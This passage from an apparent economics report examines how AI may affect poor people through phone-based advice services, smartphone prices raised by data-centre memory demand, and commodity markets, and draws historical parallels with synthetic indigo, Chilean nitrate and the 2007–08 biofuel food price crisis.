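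In Under Development, Mousa argues that access of this kind would not achieve much, because AI needs many other complements that poor countries lack. Some of these are data. A tuberculosis detection model that had performed well elsewhere flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. A dermatology app had a reported accuracy of around 70%, but when researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five diagnoses included the right one only 17% of the time. They never did for fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample. Others are organisational. Free, hands-on consulting raised productivity at Indian textile firms by 17%, but slowly, and most firms had never adopted the well-known practices involved on their own.

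Mousa's strongest point is that people need the means to act on the advice they get. A midwife can learn from an AI-enabled ultrasound scan that a pregnancy is dangerous, but the mother still needs a surgeon, blood and a power supply within reach. Farm advice often improves farmers' knowledge without reliably raising their profits, because they can't borrow money for fertilizer or find a buyer for a bigger crop. She argues that mobile money, by contrast, worked because it removed the obstacle that was holding people back.

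Trials of phone services allow a rough check on this argument, although the largest body of evidence comes from services that use people or prepared messages rather than AI. *Realizing the Potential of Digital Development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) pooled trials that sent farming advice to phones in sub-Saharan Africa and India. The advice raised the odds that farmers would use a recommended input, such as a fertilizer, by 22%, and raised yields by 4%. A 4% gain is small, but a message costs so little that it can still be well worth sending.

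Conversation seems to help children learn by phone. When schools in Botswana closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, Angrist, Bergman and Matsheng randomly assigned about 4,500 families to receive weekly maths problems by text, the same texts plus a short weekly call from a teacher, or nothing. They report in *Experimental Evidence on Learning Using Low-Tech When School Is Out* (2022) that the texts alone had no clear effect, but adding the calls raised children's test scores by 0.12 standard deviations, a modest gain for a few minutes a week. The calls needed only a basic phone. An AI tutor could make them far more cheaply than a teacher, though a child might not listen to it as readily.

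Two trials of AI itself used WhatsApp, so they needed a data connection. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel et al., 2024) followed about 1,000 pupils in Ghana, some of whom had two half-hour sessions a week with an AI maths tutor. After eight months, the tutored pupils' scores had risen by 0.37 standard deviations more than the other pupils' scores, a large effect. Some of it may reflect the extra hour of maths a week, which the other pupils didn't get. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI mentor and found no effect on average. Owners who had been doing well did better with it, and those who had been struggling did worse.

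These results support Mousa on business and farming, where advice ran into other obstacles or mainly helped people who were already ahead. They support her less on schooling, where instruction was what children lacked, though somebody still had to organise the sessions. Direct effects by phone could therefore reach many people outside the digital economy within a few years, but on this evidence most would be small. A service that could also arrange a loan or find a buyer might have larger effects, but none of these trials tested one.

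### Why GSMA's 3.4 billion is not ITU's 2 billion

Any service more advanced than a call or a text requires a phone that can go online. Estimates of how many people are not online differ by more than a billion. ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026) reports that 3.4 billion people have mobile internet coverage but do not use it, citing the 2026 edition of a yearly study by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. ITU counts 2 billion people offline.

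ITWeb's wording is slightly wrong, because the 3.4 billion includes people with no coverage. The web page for GSMA Intelligence's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) gives 4.8 billion mobile internet users at the end of 2025, or 59% of the world's population, and the 3.4 billion are everyone else. More than 90% of them have coverage, so a little over 3 billion people could connect but don't.

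The remaining difference comes from what each organisation counts. GSMA (2025) counts people who use mobile internet "on their own device". ITU counts anyone who has recently used the internet, on any device and over any connection, so it includes people who may be missing from GSMA's total, such as a woman who borrows her husband's phone or a pupil who uses a school computer. ITU put the number of people offline in 2025 at 2.1 billion, so about 1.3 billion people must be online by ITU's definition but not by GSMA's.

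Africa shows the same pattern. Networks cover 92% of Africans, but ITU estimates that 36% are online and only 28% use mobile internet on their own devices, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026). A borrowed phone is good enough for an occasional question about a crop, but it is a bad way to ask about contraception or a violent husband, and no use for an assistant meant to be available all day.

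### How data centres raise the price of a cheap phone

For most people without mobile internet of their own, the biggest obstacle is the price of a handset. At the end of 2025, an entry-level internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of average monthly income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to GSMA figures reported by ITWeb. GSMA calculated that almost 1.6 billion people with coverage could afford a $30 smartphone, and about 2.2 billion could afford a $20 one. Those prices had begun to look possible but now look much further off, mainly because of AI.

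The servers that train and run AI models need large amounts of memory. Phones need the same two kinds, working memory (DRAM) and flash storage, and a few companies make most of the world's supply of both. New factories take years to build, so when data centres order more memory, manufacturers have less to sell to phone makers and the price rises for all buyers. In the first quarter of 2026, memory cost more than twice as much as it had two quarters earlier, according to data from the market research firm Counterpoint cited by ITWeb. The price rose by another 80% to 90% in the second quarter, to at least 3.6 times its level nine months earlier.

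The shortage affects cheap phones most because memory makes up so much of their cost. The research firm Omdia estimates that memory accounted for more than 64% of the component cost of phones priced below $99 in the first quarter of 2026 (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock*). In expensive phones, the screen, cameras and processor make up more of the cost. If a phone maker paid the full second-quarter increase of 80% in memory prices and changed nothing else, the components of the cheap phone would cost about 51% more. If memory were a fifth of the cost, as it might be in an expensive phone, the increase would be 16%. Makers of expensive phones can also save money by using a simpler camera or screen, while makers of $90 phones have little room to do so.

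By the first quarter of 2026, smartphone shipments to Africa had already fallen 12% from a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Memory crisis weighs on Africa's smartphone market* (Davison, 2026). Samsung, which had large stocks, overtook Tecno, a Chinese brand that sells mainly cheap phones and had run short. Average monthly incomes are as low as $177 in Malawi, so even a small price rise can make a phone unaffordable.

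The rest of the 2026 figures are forecasts. In July, Omdia expected that shipments of phones under $400 would fall by more than 22% over the year, while shipments of those above $400 would grow by 5.7%. ITWeb reports that in September GSMA cited a forecast that worldwide smartphone shipments would have their largest yearly fall on record, mainly because the market for phones under $100 was collapsing. GSMA expected emerging markets to be among the hardest hit. Shipments could exceed both forecasts if AI companies cut their orders or memory manufacturers add capacity sooner than expected, as has happened in earlier memory booms.

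It is too early to say how many people the shortage has kept offline. About 160 million people began using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai.gr's *Τεχνολογία* (2026). Memory prices rose steeply only towards the end of 2025, so most of that slowdown must have other causes. Any large effect of the shortage would appear in the 2026 figures.

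Governments can offset part of the increase. In April 2025 South Africa scrapped a 9% luxury tax on phones costing less than 2,500 rand (about $150), and GSMA credits the change with reversing a decline in sales of entry-level models. But that tax cut can't be repeated, and the rise in memory costs is several times larger than 9%.

Through the memory shortage, AI is already indirectly affecting people who have never used it. About three years after ChatGPT's release, the AI boom was raising the price of smartphones, which many offline people were saving up to buy. The harm falls on people who were close to affording a smartphone or who need to replace a broken one. Little has changed yet for families that could not have afforded one at last year's price. Basic phones, which only make calls and send texts, should rise less in price because they need a tiny fraction of a smartphone's memory.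 The longer smartphones stay expensive, the more AI's reach among the poor will depend on services that work over an ordinary phone call.

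## Synthetic indigo and the farmers it displaced

In the memory shortage, AI raised the price of something poor people wanted to buy, but a new technology can also destroy the market for something they sell. The clearest historical case is indigo, a blue dye that Indian peasants grew for European textile mills until German chemists learned to make it from coal tar.

Bengal's indigo trade grew out of a collapse in supplies from the Americas. According to *What Is Agrarian Labour?* (van Schendel, 2015), disease and war cut exports from Guatemala around 1800, and revolutions stopped supplies from Haiti and Britain's former colonies in North America. In the Americas, forced labourers, most of them enslaved, had produced the dye on European-owned plantations. The British tried plantations in Bengal too, but these failed in a countryside where peasants held their plots by hereditary right. European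 planters came to rely on peasants to grow much of the crop.

Indigo had to be processed near the fields. Kumar (2007), in *Plantation science*, describes how workers steeped the leaves and branches in a vat of water until they fermented, then ran the liquid into a second vat. They beat air into it, by hand or, later, with steam-driven wheels, and the blue dye sank to the bottom. They boiled the dye to purify it, dried it and cut it into cakes for export. Between 1880 and 1896 the world's plant indigo was worth an average of 80 million marks a year, as much as the turnover of all Europe's coal-tar dye factories.

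Little of that money reached the growers. Kumar's *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo* explains that planters used contract law to force peasants to grow indigo for very low pay, while shippers, insurers, bankers and brokers shared the profits. Workers fell into debt and sometimes starved, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. A revolt that began in 1859 drove most planters out of Bengal and into neighbouring Bihar, where the coercion continued. In the Bihar district of Champaran, most indigo was grown under the *tinkathia* system, described in *‘The Stain of Indigo’ and Gandhi’s Satyagraha in Champaran*, a history from India's national virtual library (NVLI). Tenants had to plant indigo on three of the twenty *kathas* in every *bigha* of land, so the planter controlled 15% of the farm.

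### Thirty-two years of research, then a fast collapse

The German chemist Adolf Baeyer began working on indigo in 1865. He made it in the laboratory in 1878, and by 1883 chemists understood its structure, but nobody could make it cheaply. A product that formed indigo directly on printed cloth went on sale in 1880 at twice the price of the natural dye, and few printers bought it. In 1890 Carl Heumann, a chemist in Zurich, found a way to make indigo from naphthalene, a cheap and plentiful part of coal tar. The German chemical company BASF spent seven more years turning his method into a factory process and began selling the dye in July 1897. Its rival Hoechst soon followed. BASF's *Who we are* reports that the project took 17 years and cost 18 million gold marks, more than the company's share capital.

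Planters could have followed this work in the chemical journals, but they had reasons not to worry. Several earlier synthetic blues had failed because they faded more easily. The agricultural chemist John Augustus Voelcker urged the planters to pool their money and have an eminent scientist study every step of their process, but they did nothing because their dye was selling well.

Indian indigo lost its customers quickly after 1897. Cotton printers, the largest part of the market, wanted a pure dye that was consistent from batch to batch. Indian indigo was only about 60% colour, and the percentage varied. The English printworks at Broad Oak received its first sample cask of synthetic indigo from BASF in August 1897, and natural indigo last appears in its records in March 1900. Kumar reports that within a decade exports from Calcutta, the main port for Bihar's indigo, fell to less than a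 fifth of their 1895–96 level.

If a quantity falls by the same percentage each year, its halving time is the number of years it has been falling × ln 2 ÷ ln (start ÷ end). For Calcutta's exports, that gives 10 × 0.69 ÷ 1.61, or 4.3 years. The table's figures for land and the price of the synthetic dye use the same formula.

| | Start | End | Average time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo exports from Calcutta | 1895–96 | 1905–06: less than a fifth of the 1895–96 level | Under 4.3 years |
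| Land under indigo in India | 1896–97: about 1.6 million acres | 1913–14: under 200,000 acres | Under 6 years |
| Price of synthetic indigo per pound | August 1897: 19 pence | January 1907: 9 pence | About 9 years |

These are averages between two dates, and 1895–96 was a peak year for exports, so the true pace was uneven. The price comparison assumes both figures are for paste containing 20% indigo, the usual strength.

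The price of natural indigo seems to have fallen more slowly than sales. In January 1907 a London broker, Jules Karpeles, quoted 9 pence for a pound of 20% synthetic paste and 36 pence for a pound of Indian indigo containing 63% colour. A pound of actual colour therefore cost 45 pence in synthetic form and 57 pence in natural form. Ten years earlier, a pound of synthetic colour had cost 95 pence. If natural indigo cost about the same then, its price had fallen by about 40% by 1907. Exports had fallen by more than 80%. Price cuts could not win back printers who wanted purity, and many planters gave up the crop once it was unprofitable.

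By 1914 natural indigo had 4% of the market, according to ThePrint. At a conference in Delhi the next year, the head of India's main agricultural institute said that 90% of the world's dyers and printers had switched to synthetic indigo.

### Why the shock outran the technology

Synthetic indigo ruined most of Bihar's indigo industry in about ten years, while electricity took an average of 47 years to reach a country. Indigo's effect was faster because nobody in Bihar had to adopt anything. Dyers and printers in Europe and America made the decision to switch, and they already had the vats, credit and trained staff. They were buying a purer form of a dye they already knew how to use.

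Supply was just as concentrated. As late as 1908 the world had only three major suppliers, two German and one Swiss. A dye factory can serve another continent by making and shipping more dye. BASF's salesman Fritz Müller, who joined in 1904, covered China and most of south-east Asia, and the company's Ludwigshafen indigo was a bestseller in China, according to BASF's *1886*. Bad roads and scarce credit did not protect the growers, because the technology that displaced them was used in Germany.

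The planters tried to compete by setting up five laboratories and experimental stations in Bihar between 1898 and 1904, increasingly at the government's expense. Chemists failed to improve the vats, but botanists had some success with a variety from Java that yielded about 50% more dye. Treating its hard seeds with sulphuric acid raised germination from 3% to 95%. But in 1909 a wilt disease struck the Java plants, and nobody found a cure. The last station closed in 1913.

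Britain gave natural indigo modest protection. It refused a tariff because it was committed to free trade, but it required naval uniforms to be dyed with natural indigo until 1908, when the navy asked for the cheaper synthetic dye.

### Who lost, and who was glad to stop

The planters and their financiers lost the most money. One planter had estimated the capital invested in the industry at £4.5 million. Gillanders, Arbuthnot and Co., which had financed scores of indigo factories, sold its holdings one after another and in 1906 offered the last for a tenth of its value. But planters had alternatives. Some went home to Britain or moved elsewhere in the empire. Others turned their indigo works into sugar factories or planted tobacco and flax. In 1905 the Bihar Indigo Planters' Association dropped the word "indigo" from its name.

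Indigo's decline had mixed effects on tenants. A family that had been forced to grow indigo on 15% of its land for poor pay could gain by switching to another crop. However, planters in Champaran used their power as landlords to pass their losses on to tenants. Many released tenants from the obligation to grow indigo only in return for permanently higher rents or a lump sum that poor families had to borrow. *The Political Economy of Indigo farming in India and Champaran Satyagraha* (Singh, 2017) finds that falling returns and competition from the synthetic dye made peasants more vulnerable.

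The First World War then cut off German supplies, and British dyers asked for Indian indigo again. Tenants in Champaran were still under the old obligation when Mohandas Gandhi arrived in April 1917 to investigate their complaints. His campaign led to a law that abolished the tinkathia system in 1918. Hoffmann-Ihde credits him in *Indigo* with ending exploitative indigo production in Bihar. Synthetic dye had already displaced most of the crop, but the obligation ended only after a political campaign, 21 years after BASF's first sales.

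The labourers who worked the vats had no land to replant and no capital to move. When a factory switched to sugar, some of their seasonal work probably survived. Nobody seems to have counted how many found other jobs when a factory closed.

### Chilean nitrate fell more slowly

BASF soon threatened a second export industry. Miners in Chile's Atacama desert dug up sodium nitrate, which farmers used as fertilizer and armies used to make explosives. In 1913 BASF opened the first factory to use the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia. At the time, Chile supplied more than half of the world's commercial nitrogen. Its share took roughly 15 years to halve, reaching about a quarter by the late 1920s, and then fell to less than a tenth in the early 1930s.

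The tonnage held up even longer. Chile exported about as much nitrate in 1929 as in 1913, between 2.5 and 3 million tonnes, because the world was using far more nitrogen. Exports then fell by around 90% in three years. Employment in the nitrate fields dropped from about 60,000 in the mid-1920s to under 10,000. People who had never worked in the nitrate fields suffered as well, because nitrate taxes had for decades supplied up to half of the Chilean government's revenue.

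Several things delayed the collapse. Ammonia factories needed steel vessels that could withstand very high pressure, and few companies outside Germany knew how to build them. Allied armies bought Chilean nitrate in huge quantities during the First World War. In the 1920s the American Guggenheim family introduced a cheaper way of refining lower-grade ore.

But the war also made the eventual fall steeper. The British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, so the German government paid for ammonia plants on a scale that no private company would have risked. After 1918 other governments wanted their own supply of explosives and supported plants of their own. These plants were in place when the Depression cut farm incomes, and several countries then shut out imports to protect their factories.

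Indigo growers had no such protection, because demand for blue cloth was not growing fast enough to make room for both natural and synthetic indigo. How quickly a substitute displaces growers therefore depends on more than its price. They may have years to adjust if the whole market is expanding or if new factories are hard to build, but government money can shorten that time.

### Crops that a factory might replace

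Substitutes already exist for many crops that poor farmers sell. Most of these substitutes came from ordinary chemistry, food science and genetic engineering, and AI has so far played a small part. AI could help more with finding new recipes and enzymes, the proteins that carry out chemical reactions in living cells. The Chilean food company NotCo, for example, uses AI to find mixtures of plant ingredients that imitate milk and meat.

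Vanilla farming has survived the longest. Chemists first made vanillin, vanilla's main flavour compound, in 1874, and factories now supply nearly all the vanillin that food companies use. Yet tens of thousands of families in Madagascar still grow vanilla and sell it at many times the price of the synthetic flavour.

Natural rubber lost part of its market to synthetic rubber in a few years. After Japan captured the plantations of south-east Asia in 1942, the United States built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing by the end of the war. But natural rubber, most of it from small farms, still supplies nearly half of world rubber demand. It resists heat and tearing better than synthetic rubber, so makers of tyres for aircraft and heavy trucks depend on it.

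*Cocoa* faces newer competition. Its price passed $12,000 a tonne in December 2024, several times the usual level, after poor harvests in West Africa. That gave confectioners a reason to try substitutes. The German company Planet A Foods sells an imitation chocolate based on sunflower seeds, and in 2024 the commodity trader Cargill agreed to distribute a cocoa-free product made by the American company Voyage Foods. These products can replace cocoa most easily in coatings and fillings, where other flavours hide the difference. Companies are also growing cocoa cells in tanks, but that is much further from large-scale production.

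Palm oil is harder to undercut because it costs only around a dollar a kilogram. C16 Biosciences, an American company, makes a similar oil from yeast and has sold it in cosmetics, where buyers will pay more. Making it for cooking would require far larger tanks and much lower costs.

An effort to replace a crop with a manufactured substitute can fail even when the science works, as happened with the malaria drug artemisinin. Farmers in China, Vietnam and East Africa grow sweet wormwood, the plant it comes from. In 2013 the French drug company Sanofi began large-scale production using yeast that scientists had engineered to make a closely related compound. The factory could have met perhaps a third of world demand. But farmers had planted so much wormwood that natural artemisinin became cheaper, and by 2015 Sanofi had stopped production.

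Baeyer, Heumann and others spent 25 years finding a practical way to make indigo, and BASF then spent seven years building the process. If AI shortened the first stage to months, the second would still take time, and the Sanofi case shows that the finished factory might still be unable to compete with farms. Crops are most exposed to factory-made substitutes when most of their value lies in a single compound that sells for a high price per kilogram. Patchouli, a perfume ingredient grown on small farms in Indonesia, fits that description better than palm oil, and a yeast-made alternative has been on sale since 2014.

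Buyers may also go on preferring the original. Indigo planters counted on this, arguing that the other substances in their dye gave it a richer colour. One of them, Keith MacDonald, wrote that "one might as well call albumen an egg" as call the German product indigo. In a public trial at a textile mill in Cawnpore, the planters' scientist Cyril Bergtheil dyed matching pieces of woollen cloth with natural and synthetic indigo, using equal amounts of the main colouring compound, and the natural dye gave the deeper shade each time. Wool dyers remained among the last customers for natural indigo, but Kumar concludes that the trial failed to change the market.

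The same argument has worked much better for vanilla, probably because shoppers, rather than manufacturers, make the choice. Shoppers could not tell which dye was in a coat, and the planters failed to persuade the British government to make manufacturers disclose it. With vanilla they can check the bottle, because American law reserves the words "vanilla extract" for a product made from real beans. Even so, there may not be enough loyal customers to support every grower. Chocolate eaters might pay extra for a bar of real cocoa, but few will check whether the coating on a cheap biscuit contains any.

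Today's growers would find it harder to switch crops than the peasants of Bihar did. Indigo occupied a field for a season, and a family free of its contract could plant something else the next year. Cocoa, rubber and oil palm trees take several years to produce anything and then bear for decades, so a farmer who plants one now will still depend on the crop's price in the 2040s.

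## Food and metal prices

The indigo growers lost their buyers. A rise in food prices can hurt far more people, because almost every poor household buys some food, including most of those that farm. World food prices jumped in 2007 and 2008, partly because American and European drivers had begun using fuel made from crops that poor people ate.

### Maize for cars

World food prices rose by 130% between January 2002 and June 2008, and by 56% in the last year and a half alone. Mitchell (2008) looked for the causes in *A Note on Rising Food Prices*, a World Bank working paper. Poor harvests could not explain the start of the rise, because grain prices began to climb in 2005, after a record crop 10% larger than the average of the previous three crops.

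American policy had increased demand for maize, the crop used to make the country's ethanol. A 2005 law required the country to use 7.5 billion gallons of renewable fuel a year by 2012. Companies that blended ethanol into petrol received a tax credit of 51 cents a gallon, and an import tariff of 54 cents a gallon kept out cheaper ethanol made from Brazilian sugar cane. By the 2007/08 season, ethanol took a quarter of the American maize crop. Between 2004 and 2007 it absorbed 70% of the growth in the world's maize harvest, although it still used only 11% of the total.

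The price rise spread to other crops because they competed for the same land. In 2007 American farmers planted 23% more maize and 16% less soybean, and soybean prices rose by 75% in a year. In the main wheat-exporting countries, farmers planted an extra 8.4 million hectares of rapeseed and sunflower between 2001 and 2007, largely because European rules encouraged biodiesel. Mitchell calculated that this land could have grown 26 million tonnes of wheat in 2007. If farmers had used it for wheat throughout those years, world wheat stocks would have stayed close to their 2001 level instead of falling by almost half.

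A shock to some crops can raise the price of others. Rice almost tripled in price between January and April 2008, even though biofuel producers did not use it and its harvests and stocks changed little. Wheat prices had risen 88% during 2007, and governments feared grain shortages. India banned rice exports in October 2007, other exporters also restricted exports, and importing countries hurried to buy more.

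### How much was due to biofuels?

Mitchell estimated the effect of biofuels indirectly, by first accounting for other causes. He calculated that higher energy prices had added 15 to 20 percentage points to food prices and the weak dollar about 20, which together explained 25–30% of the rise. He attributed most of the remaining 70–75% to biofuels and their knock-on effects, including low stocks, export bans and speculation.

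This method attributes nearly all of the otherwise unexplained price increase to biofuels. It also adds effects that would normally compound. If energy and the dollar raised prices by 35–40%, and the remaining causes multiplied that higher price until it reached 230% of its starting level, the unexplained share is between 60% and 64%. The original estimate was controversial from the start. Someone leaked a draft to *The Guardian*, and the American ethanol lobby hosted a rebuttal, Urbanchuk's *Critique of World Bank Working Paper “A Note of Rising Food Prices”* (2008).

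Other estimates came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the economist Keith Collins, the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers. Mitchell's paper and a report by the energy research firm BNEF list them.

| Estimate | Price it refers to | Effect of biofuels |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | World food commodities, 2002–08 | 70–75% of the rise, with knock-on effects |
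| IMF | Maize | 70% of the rise |
| IMF | Soybeans | 40% of the rise |
| Collins | Maize, 2006–08 | About 60% of the rise |
| IFPRI | Average of all grains | 30% of the rise |
| FAO | Food | 10% of the rise |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Food in American shops, over 12 months | Raised prices by about 3% |

Much of the disagreement is about which price to explain. The White House figure is low partly because American shoppers buy processed foods such as breakfast cereal, and grain makes up little of their cost. A family that buys maize by the sack pays a price much closer to that of grain. For such a family the plausible range is about 30% to 70%, and even 30% is a large effect when the price has doubled.

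### From export prices to village markets

All but one of these estimates concern prices on world or American farm markets. What a family pays also depends on freight, exchange rates, taxes and the local harvest. Suppose imported grain makes up half the price of flour in a village shop, and milling, transport and the shopkeeper's margin make up the rest. If only the grain price doubles, the flour costs 50% more. The weak dollar also softened the rise for people who earned in stronger currencies. According to Mitchell, the dollar lost 26%, adjusted for inflation, between January 2002 and June 2008 against the currencies of the countries that buy American crops. Some governments cut their tariffs on imported food. Export bans also protected consumers, but only in the countries that imposed them. In the weeks after India stopped exporting rice, Thailand's export price rose steadily, and countries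 that imported rice had to pay the higher price.

The increase still reached shoppers in many poor countries. Pannell Discussions' *The world food price crisis of 2007* lists riots over high food prices in countries including Bangladesh, Egypt, Mozambique and Senegal. It is unclear from the riots how much of a local price increase came from world markets. Some of the increase probably came from expensive fuel and local shortages, and would have happened without any ethanol.

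Even with that allowance, the effect was quick. In early 2008, less than three years after the American fuel law, food riots broke out in countries such as Haiti, where most people had never owned a car.

### Deaton's rule

Deaton (1989), in *Rice Prices and Income Distribution in Thailand*, gave a simple way to work out which households gain from dearer grain, which lose, and by how much. As a share of the household's spending:

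*Gain or loss = (value of grain sold − value of grain bought) ÷ total spending × percentage change in price*

Grain that a household grows and eats itself does not affect how much the household gains or loses when the price changes. Suppose a household spends 40% of its budget on grain and sells grain worth 10% of its budget, perhaps because it needs cash at harvest time and runs out of food months later. If the price rises by 20%, the household loses (40% − 10%) × 20%, or 6% of its budget. A household that sells grain worth 50% of its budget and spends 10% on grain gains 8%.

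Deaton applied the rule to a survey of 11,893 Thai households from 1981–82. The average village household grew rice worth about 30% of its spending and ate less than half of that rice, so a 20% rise in price would have left it roughly 3% better off. Households in Bangkok spent only 4% of their budgets on rice and would have lost less than 1%. Villagers at every income level would have gained on average, and those in the middle would have gained most. Thailand is a major rice exporter, but in most poor countries the majority of poor rural households buy more staple food than they sell.

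The rule is accurate only for small changes, because it assumes that people keep buying and selling the same amounts. When the price of rice triples, families switch to cassava or eat less meat, so they lose less than the rule predicts. If they sell a cow or take a child out of school, some of the loss comes later.

The rule also leaves out wages. When grain prices rise, farmers plant more grain and hire more workers, which can raise wages even for families with no land. If the first household earned half its income from farm work, a 12% rise in wages would cancel its 6% loss. But wages may take several seasons to catch up, and until then a family that cannot borrow still has to buy food at the higher prices.

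Pannell Discussions reports the usual estimate, that the crisis pushed another 130 to 155 million people into poverty. Economists applied the price increases to household surveys, much as in Deaton's calculation, and worked out how many families would fall below the poverty line. This method compares people with how they would have fared at the old prices, so where incomes were growing fast, a family could be made poorer by the price rise and still be better off than a few years earlier.

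### AI's share of copper, electricity and gas

Data centres, like ethanol plants, are a new kind of buyer that spends rich customers' money on goods poor people also depend on. This demand has already raised the price of cheap phones through a shortage of memory chips, but AI's purchases are still a small part of the metal and energy markets.

S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that data centres and the power supply built for them took 1.1 million of the 28 million tonnes of copper used worldwide in 2025, or about 4%. It projects 2.5 million of 42 million tonnes by 2040, or about 6%. These figures cover all data centres, including those that run ordinary websites or mine cryptocurrency. Google helped to fund the study, as did several copper-mining companies, which benefit when investors expect a shortage.

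Other estimates are lower. The Chinese broker Minmetals Securities puts AI's share below 3%, which it considers too little to affect the market's balance, according to 金融界's *五矿证券：矿端趋紧推升铜价新高 AI有成长为结构性需求增量潜力* (2026). In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centre growth would need about 2% of the world's copper in 2030, as quoted in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*.

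Copper nevertheless reached a record price of $14,779 a tonne in London on 8 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). Expected American tariffs had more to do with this than AI did. Traders were shipping metal into the United States before any tariff took effect, which left less for buyers elsewhere, according to IANS's *Copper hits record high above $14,500 on US tariff fears* (2026). Supply was also short because accidents and other disruptions had cut mine output by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025. That was more copper than the world's data centres used, according to *Acid test*, an article on the trade site Mining.com.

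By 24 November the copper price had dropped to $11,826. MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) lists doubts about future AI demand among the reasons, along with weak Chinese demand and new tariff fears. On 4 December the price was about $12,051, according to 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026). So far, investors' beliefs about how much copper AI will need may have moved the price as much as AI's actual use of copper.

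Unlike food and metals, electricity cannot be shipped across an ocean, so demand from American data centres will not raise bills in Lusaka. S&P Global expects data centres' share of American electricity use to rise from 5% in 2025 to as much as 14% in 2030. In the Middle East and Africa, it expects a share of around 2–4%.

Gas could spread the effect further, since tankers ship it around the world. If American power stations burned more of it for data centres, less would be left to export, and fertilizer made from gas could become more expensive in Africa. In 2026, though, war had a far larger effect on energy prices than AI could have had. The World Bank (2025) forecast that commodity prices would fall by 7% in 2026, but warned that AI could push up the cost of energy, copper and aluminium. It now expects commodity prices to rise by 23%, and energy prices by 32% (World Bank, *Commodity Prices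 Set to Increase by 23% in 2026*, 2026). The Bank attributes the rise to causes including the war in the Middle East and problems with grain shipments in the Black Sea (MarineLink, *World Bank*, 2026). Nordqvist's *Commodity shocks are spreading from energy to food and metals* (2026) forecasts that food commodity prices will rise by about 10% in 2026 and another 7% in 2027.

The war also exposed a link between copper and food. Half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) explains that the sulphuric acid made from it is used both to make fertilizer and to extract copper from ore. When acid is scarce, mines and fertilizer factories bid against each other for it. A copper boom could therefore raise fertilizer prices a little even if data centres burned no gas.

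### From a Zambian mine to a village

Poor countries also sell these metals. Copper brings in about 70% of Zambia's export earnings, so Zambians ought to gain if AI raises its price.

Zambia mines around 850,000 tonnes of copper a year. If the price rises by $1,000 a tonne, the mines, most of which are majority foreign-owned, take in an extra $850 million. At current prices the government collects a 10% royalty on the increase, or $85 million. If the rest is all profit, company tax at 30% brings in another $230 million. The total is $315 million, or about $15 for each of Zambia's 21 million people. The true figure would be lower, because companies can deduct past investment from their taxable profits.

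The government then decides where the money goes. Zambia defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, and creditors still have a claim on its revenue. But the state also funds programmes that reach remote villages, including free secondary schooling since 2022, cash transfers to more than a million households and subsidised fertilizer. The money also affects people through the exchange rate, without any government decision. When more dollars come into the country, the kwacha tends to strengthen, and imported fuel and fertilizer become cheaper. Farmers who grow cotton or tobacco for export lose income, since each dollar they earn buys less at home.

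The last big copper boom did little for most villages in Zambia. The price of copper rose from under $2,000 a tonne in 2003 to more than $8,000 in 2011, and the country's economy grew by around 7% a year, but rural poverty fell only from about 80% in 2006 to 77% in 2015. Families near a mine are more likely to benefit, even if none of them works there, because miners spend their wages in local shops and markets.

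New mining jobs, however, depend on how much copper is mined, which responds slowly to price. The average mine takes about 17 years from discovery to production, according to *Acid test*, and even the expansion of Zambia's Lumwana mine will not produce its first copper until 2028. A family near Lumwana may well earn more because of AI, but any gain for a family in the east of the country, far from any copper mine, would come mainly through the government budget and the exchange rate. That family buys almost no copper, so a high price would do it little direct harm, though it would make a power line to its village more expensive because the wire and transformers contain copper.

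### Would transformative AI make necessities dearer or cheaper?

None of the current shares is large enough to change many lives. Transformative AI would have a larger effect, but people who think about it disagree even on whether it would raise or lower prices.

Some expect necessities to become more expensive. If AI made its owners and their customers very rich, they would compete with poor people for land, energy and minerals, whose supply is hard to expand. Even rich people can eat only so much, so machines could add more to demand. Ethanol was so disruptive because a car can use far more maize as fuel than its driver could eat. Data centres and robots could similarly use very large amounts of energy.

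Others expect AI to make food and energy cheaper. It could help scientists breed better crops, design cheaper solar panels and find new ore deposits. The history of farming supports this view. Grain became much cheaper after inflation during the twentieth century, even though the world's population nearly quadrupled, because yields rose faster than demand.

The outcome depends on how quickly supply responds. For fairly small changes, economists use this approximation:

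*Percentage change in price = (growth in demand − growth in supply) ÷ (response of buyers + response of producers)*

The growth terms are the percentage increases in what buyers would purchase and producers would sell at the old price. The two responses are the percentage fall in purchases and the percentage rise in supply when the price rises by 1%. Suppose AI adds 4% to demand for a metal. In the first year, mines can add little output and builders have already chosen their materials, so the responses might add up to 0.3, and the price would rise by 13%. After ten years they might add up to 1.5, and the price would be less than 3% higher than it would have been without AI. If AI had also helped miners supply 10% more at the old price, the price would be 4% lower than without AI. These numbers are illustrative, and S&P Global considered it premature to estimate AI's wider effects on copper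 supply or demand.

Land seems unlikely to be a major constraint on moderate growth. A square kilometre of solar farm in a sunny place produces roughly 0.1 terawatt-hours a year, so doubling the world's annual electricity supply of about 30,000 terawatt-hours would take some 300,000 square kilometres, about the area of Italy. Using only farmland would take up about 2% of the world's cropland, but many of the panels could go in deserts instead. A tenfold increase would take ten times as much land or more, and the location of the panels would then greatly affect food prices.

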